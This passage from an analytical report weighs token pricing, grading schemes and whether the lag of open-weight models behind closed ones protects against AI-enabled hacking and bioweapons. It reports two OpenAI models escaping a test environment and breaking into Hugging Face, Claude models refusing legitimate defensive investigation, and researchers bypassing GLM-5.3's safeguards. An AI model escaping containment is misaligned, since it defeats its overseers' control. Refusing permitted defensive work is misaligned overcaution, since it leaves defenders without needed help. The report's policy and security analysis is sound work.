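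The condition about standardisation is harder to meet than Xing allows. Sellers all quote prices per million tokens, but a token is not a fixed quantity of text, as Anthropic's 30 percent change shows. In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) proposes charging for the size of the model's output after compression by a standard program. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so a seller would gain little by padding its answers. The buyer would pay nothing for input or reasoning, so the seller would have a reason to keep the cost of processing both low.

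Free input would be a serious problem for agents. In the programming work that Nishball and colleagues do with Claude, the model processes about 300 tokens of input for every token of output. A price per kilobyte of output that covered this input would be far too high for customers who want a long report from a short request. They would go elsewhere, and the price would have to rise again for those who stayed. Sarantinos expects cheaper storage of repeated text to shrink the problem. Sarantinos also wants prices to change every few minutes so that sellers can keep up with their costs, but this would not stop customers with short requests from leaving.

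The market would also need someone to certify quality, because buyers often can't tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. Even hosts of the same open-weight model, He and colleagues found, can differ widely in accuracy without the difference showing in their prices. Sarantinos wants independent graders to test models on freshly generated questions, so that developers can't train on them. Graders would also slip test questions into real traffic, perhaps one request in 2,000, to catch hosts that quietly switch to a more heavily quantised version. They would give the best public model a grade of 100 and the others lower grades, and adjust all the grades whenever a better model appeared.

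Those moving grades make a long contract risky. A seller who promises to deliver tokens at grade 97 in six months has to supply something nearly as good as the best model that exists then, whatever that costs, while a seller of wheat knows what a given grade will require. If the grade were fixed, the token seller would also know what to deliver, but the contract would be for an ageing model that fewer and fewer people wanted.

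Sarantinos's company, Veltisto, is developing such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Under the proposal, the grader would also buy tokens from developers, choose which model handles each request, and resell the output at a small markup. A grader that most buyers trusted could decide which developers got customers. Sarantinos relies on competing graders to limit one another's power, and on buyers' ability to leave and run open-weight models on their own hardware.

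## Whether a delay of months protects against dangerous uses

Many buyers can accept a model that is a few months behind the best one. People who defend computer networks have those months to prepare before criminals can download models as capable as today's closed ones.

A dangerous ability usually becomes available in stages. It appears first in a closed model, and the developer decides who may use that model. Some months later it appears in an open-weight model, which anyone who can rent enough hardware can run without the developer's filters. Eventually it appears in a model that runs on a home computer, where no hosting company can see what the user is doing.

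Hacking has already gone through the first two stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Four months later, Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) found that the model could build complete attacks too.

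Mythos Preview's ability will probably take longer to reach home computers. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming card matched frontier scores within a year. At that pace, a gaming card would run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by April 2027. But Osman forecast about 18 months for GLM-5.2, an older model than GLM-5.3.

Attackers don't have to wait for that, because renting is cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

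### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160 on the hacking version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October, but only four or five months behind when it was released in August. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

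AISI tested models on 70 tasks, each for a particular skill, and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break into, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 on the single-skill tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

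A third estimate comes from Lyptus Research, which measured how long hacking tasks would take a person and which models could do them. The Decoder reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could do was also doubling every 5.7 months, so closed models could do hacking tasks about twice as long as open models could.

AISI repeated its comparison using newer models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and concluded that the lag had broadly held.

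| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, on single tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, on long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, on long attacks | About 5 months |

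The measurements agree fairly well, but a single model can be much further behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Its successor, whose weights came out in November, matched a frontier model from June on AISI's networks. Defenders who had judged the danger by Kimi K3 would have overestimated how much time they had.

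### What defenders did with the time

Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

Fixing the flaws has gone more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. If those fixes took the seven months since April, the rate was about 31 a month, and clearing the rest at that rate would take 13 years. The rate will surely rise, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list. But while AI has made flaws much easier to find, people,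 many of them volunteers, still have to check each report and make sure that a fix doesn't break something else.

Whether six months is enough depends on the slowest step. Suppose a company that makes hospital equipment learns of a flaw after one month, takes three months to write and test a fix, and waits four more for hospitals to install it. The fix is in place after eight months, but a free model that can find the flaw arrives after six, so the hospitals are exposed for two months. Delaying the free model by two months or installing the fix twice as fast would close the gap.

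### The case for slowing the spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a well-known case for delay. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as states do with the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. That means keeping track of advanced chips, guarding the weights of the most capable models, and building in safeguards against misuse. (Another part of the strategy concerns rival states, which would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt.)

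American policy has since expanded to cover distillation. In April 2026 the White House promised to work with American companies to identify foreign distillation campaigns, according to an AP report carried by PBS (2026).

A temporary restriction can be useful. In the hospital example, two extra months are enough. Few organisations can publish a model with the newest abilities, so a government would have to persuade or compel only a handful of them. Advanced chips are also physical objects made in a small number of factories. While the delay lasts, defenders can use a better model than most attackers have.

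Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. These controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but the compute needed for a given ability shrinks every year, while the amount of uranium in a bomb does not. A government that wanted to keep an AI ability scarce would therefore have to watch more and smaller buyers over time.

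AI chips already appear to be reaching China despite export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade records for April 2024 to June 2025 in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The $3.2 billion difference doesn't prove smuggling, but it fits known cases. A few billion dollars of chips is little compared with what American companies buy, so the controls can still slow large training runs, but it is plenty for running a model that someone else has trained.

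Restricting models can also take tools away from defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The staff then got useful help from a quantised version of GLM-5.2. A closed developer could fix this by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but a defender under attack may not have time to apply.

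Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes more broadly that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, calls that overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case doesn't really settle this, since the company's staff are far better at using AI than most hospital staff.

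### The case for using the interval

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and focusing on preparing for them. She calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines as the period between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. She considers making the most of these buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread.

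Preparation works even without the cooperation of every country that could publish a model. It also protects against attackers who never needed an open-weight model, such as a foreign intelligence service with a good model of its own. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its equipment is safe from that flaw whoever finds it. If the feared ability turns out to be less dangerous than expected, the hospital still has better equipment, whereas a ban would have needlessly deprived people of useful models.

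The main weakness of a delay is that defenders have to use it to fix flaws, and many organisations lack the money or staff to do so. The backlog of unfixed flaws is evidence of this. Some old equipment no longer has a maker to fix it. Defenders also have to know about a new ability and be able to use it, so a delay does little for a small software project that hasn't been invited into a programme like Glasswing.

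New buffers also start before the old ones end. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, six points above Mythos Preview. A company still fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April could soon have another list from a better model. Each list may be shorter than the last as software improves, but nobody knows yet.

Restriction and preparation can be combined, since restriction lengthens the delay and preparation uses it. The main conflict between them is over how much freedom to give up for an extra month, which helps a lot when fixes are nearly ready to install but very little if maintainers are years behind.

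### The debate in Washington

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists the main restrictions on Chinese models that American officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department thought about adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for access from the United States, and drafted rules aimed at open-source models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all of these plans.

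Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model's strong results revived the idea. Over the following weeks, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. This account comes from The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting.

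Supporters of restrictions warned about hidden backdoors and hacking. Opponents replied that restrictions would benefit the leading closed developers most. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that these companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. Nearly 200 start-ups also wrote to the administration that they couldn't afford frontier models and depended on Chinese ones, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. Even OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter on open weights that Microsoft published, though The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers had business interests in open models.

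Some proposals stopped short of a full ban. The White House leaned for a time towards banning only particular models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argued that any model, Chinese or American, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could sell access to it in the United States.

The administration backed off after the industry objected. Its AI framework relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in early August that the framework left out open models. That ruled out a general ban for now, but less direct pressure remained possible. One of Axios' sources had already described government purchasing rules and public campaigns as a slower and more durable way to get American companies to drop Chinese models.

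Most of these measures would have done little to protect against criminals. A ban on hosting Kimi K3 in the United States binds American companies, but a criminal can download the weights elsewhere or rent the model from a host in another country. To lengthen the delay, a measure has to change what Chinese developers publish, and excluding them from the American market is a weak way to do that when the model is free. The measures made more sense as protection against backdoors or as trade policy.

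### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also weaken one of a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company says it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent.

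This kind of safeguard suits published weights better than filters and trained refusals do, because a user who wants the model to have knowledge it never acquired would have to collect suitable material and train the model on it.

The reduction was small, however. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33 percent on the same test. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than that, and the removal reduced this gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from getting better at programming and at long tasks generally, which customers want. Removing those abilities too would leave a developer with little to publish. AISI's December result also suggests that the removal had a small effect, since the trimmed model still performed about as well as Mythos 5.

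One developer's restraint also does little if another publishes an equally capable model without similar restraint. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a reason to publish such a comparison, but CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits.

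### Whether attacks have increased

The best demonstration of what attackers could now do is *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of compute each. Preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same spending. No safeguards stopped the researchers, including those of the companies that hosted the model. The researchers urge software makers to get fixes to users faster, and make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

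Attackers seem to be using more flaws than before. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures that the French site Clubic reported. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400.

A stricter official count, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited, has risen less. CISA added 246 flaws to the list by the end of September 2026, compared with 245 in all of 2025, according to Stevenson (2026), *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*. At that pace, it would add about 328 in 2026, a third more than in 2025.

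Incident counts don't show a consistent trend. A privacy group recorded 1,969 data breaches in the United States in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent fewer than a year earlier (Stevenson). British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator between July and September, the most in any quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). The previous record was set in 2023, when AI was much less useful to hackers, so a high count alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. Some security firms say they are turning clients away because of AI-assisted attacks, but others in the industry disagree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

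*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Greater interest in the subject could explain part of the rise, since the database counts published reports. Only 119 of its 289 entries since 2023 name the model, so it is hard to tell how many attackers used open-weight models.

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. The second poll came only weeks after GLM-5.3's release, and before a wave of serious flaws the following month that people in the industry named "Black October".

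That wave unsettled Lambert, who had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he mostly stands by this but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how everyone maintains software. He still thinks that finding a flaw is only one of several steps an attacker must complete, and he expects people to muddle through.

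So far the evidence fits his description of faster trouble better than the disaster others predicted, but it doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken. GLM-5.3 came out at most five months after defenders began using Mythos Preview, and they had fixed some of the worst flaws by then. If GLM-5.3 had been free in April, the record might look worse. Criminals also need time to learn new tools, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public only since November.

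### Why biology is different

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. One likely reason is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is hard to learn from text.

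The trial tested models from mid-2025, which free models have since surpassed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models were not capable enough to turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it provides little evidence about what a novice, or a trained biologist, could do with the open-weight models of late 2026.

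A six-month delay also protects less in biology. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a week, but developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and getting every company that makes DNA to screen its orders can take years. Biologists defending against an outbreak also don't usually need a model that will help a stranger start one. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model that gives real help with biological weapons than for one that is good at finding flaws in browsers, even though the evidence of harm from existing models is weaker for biology.
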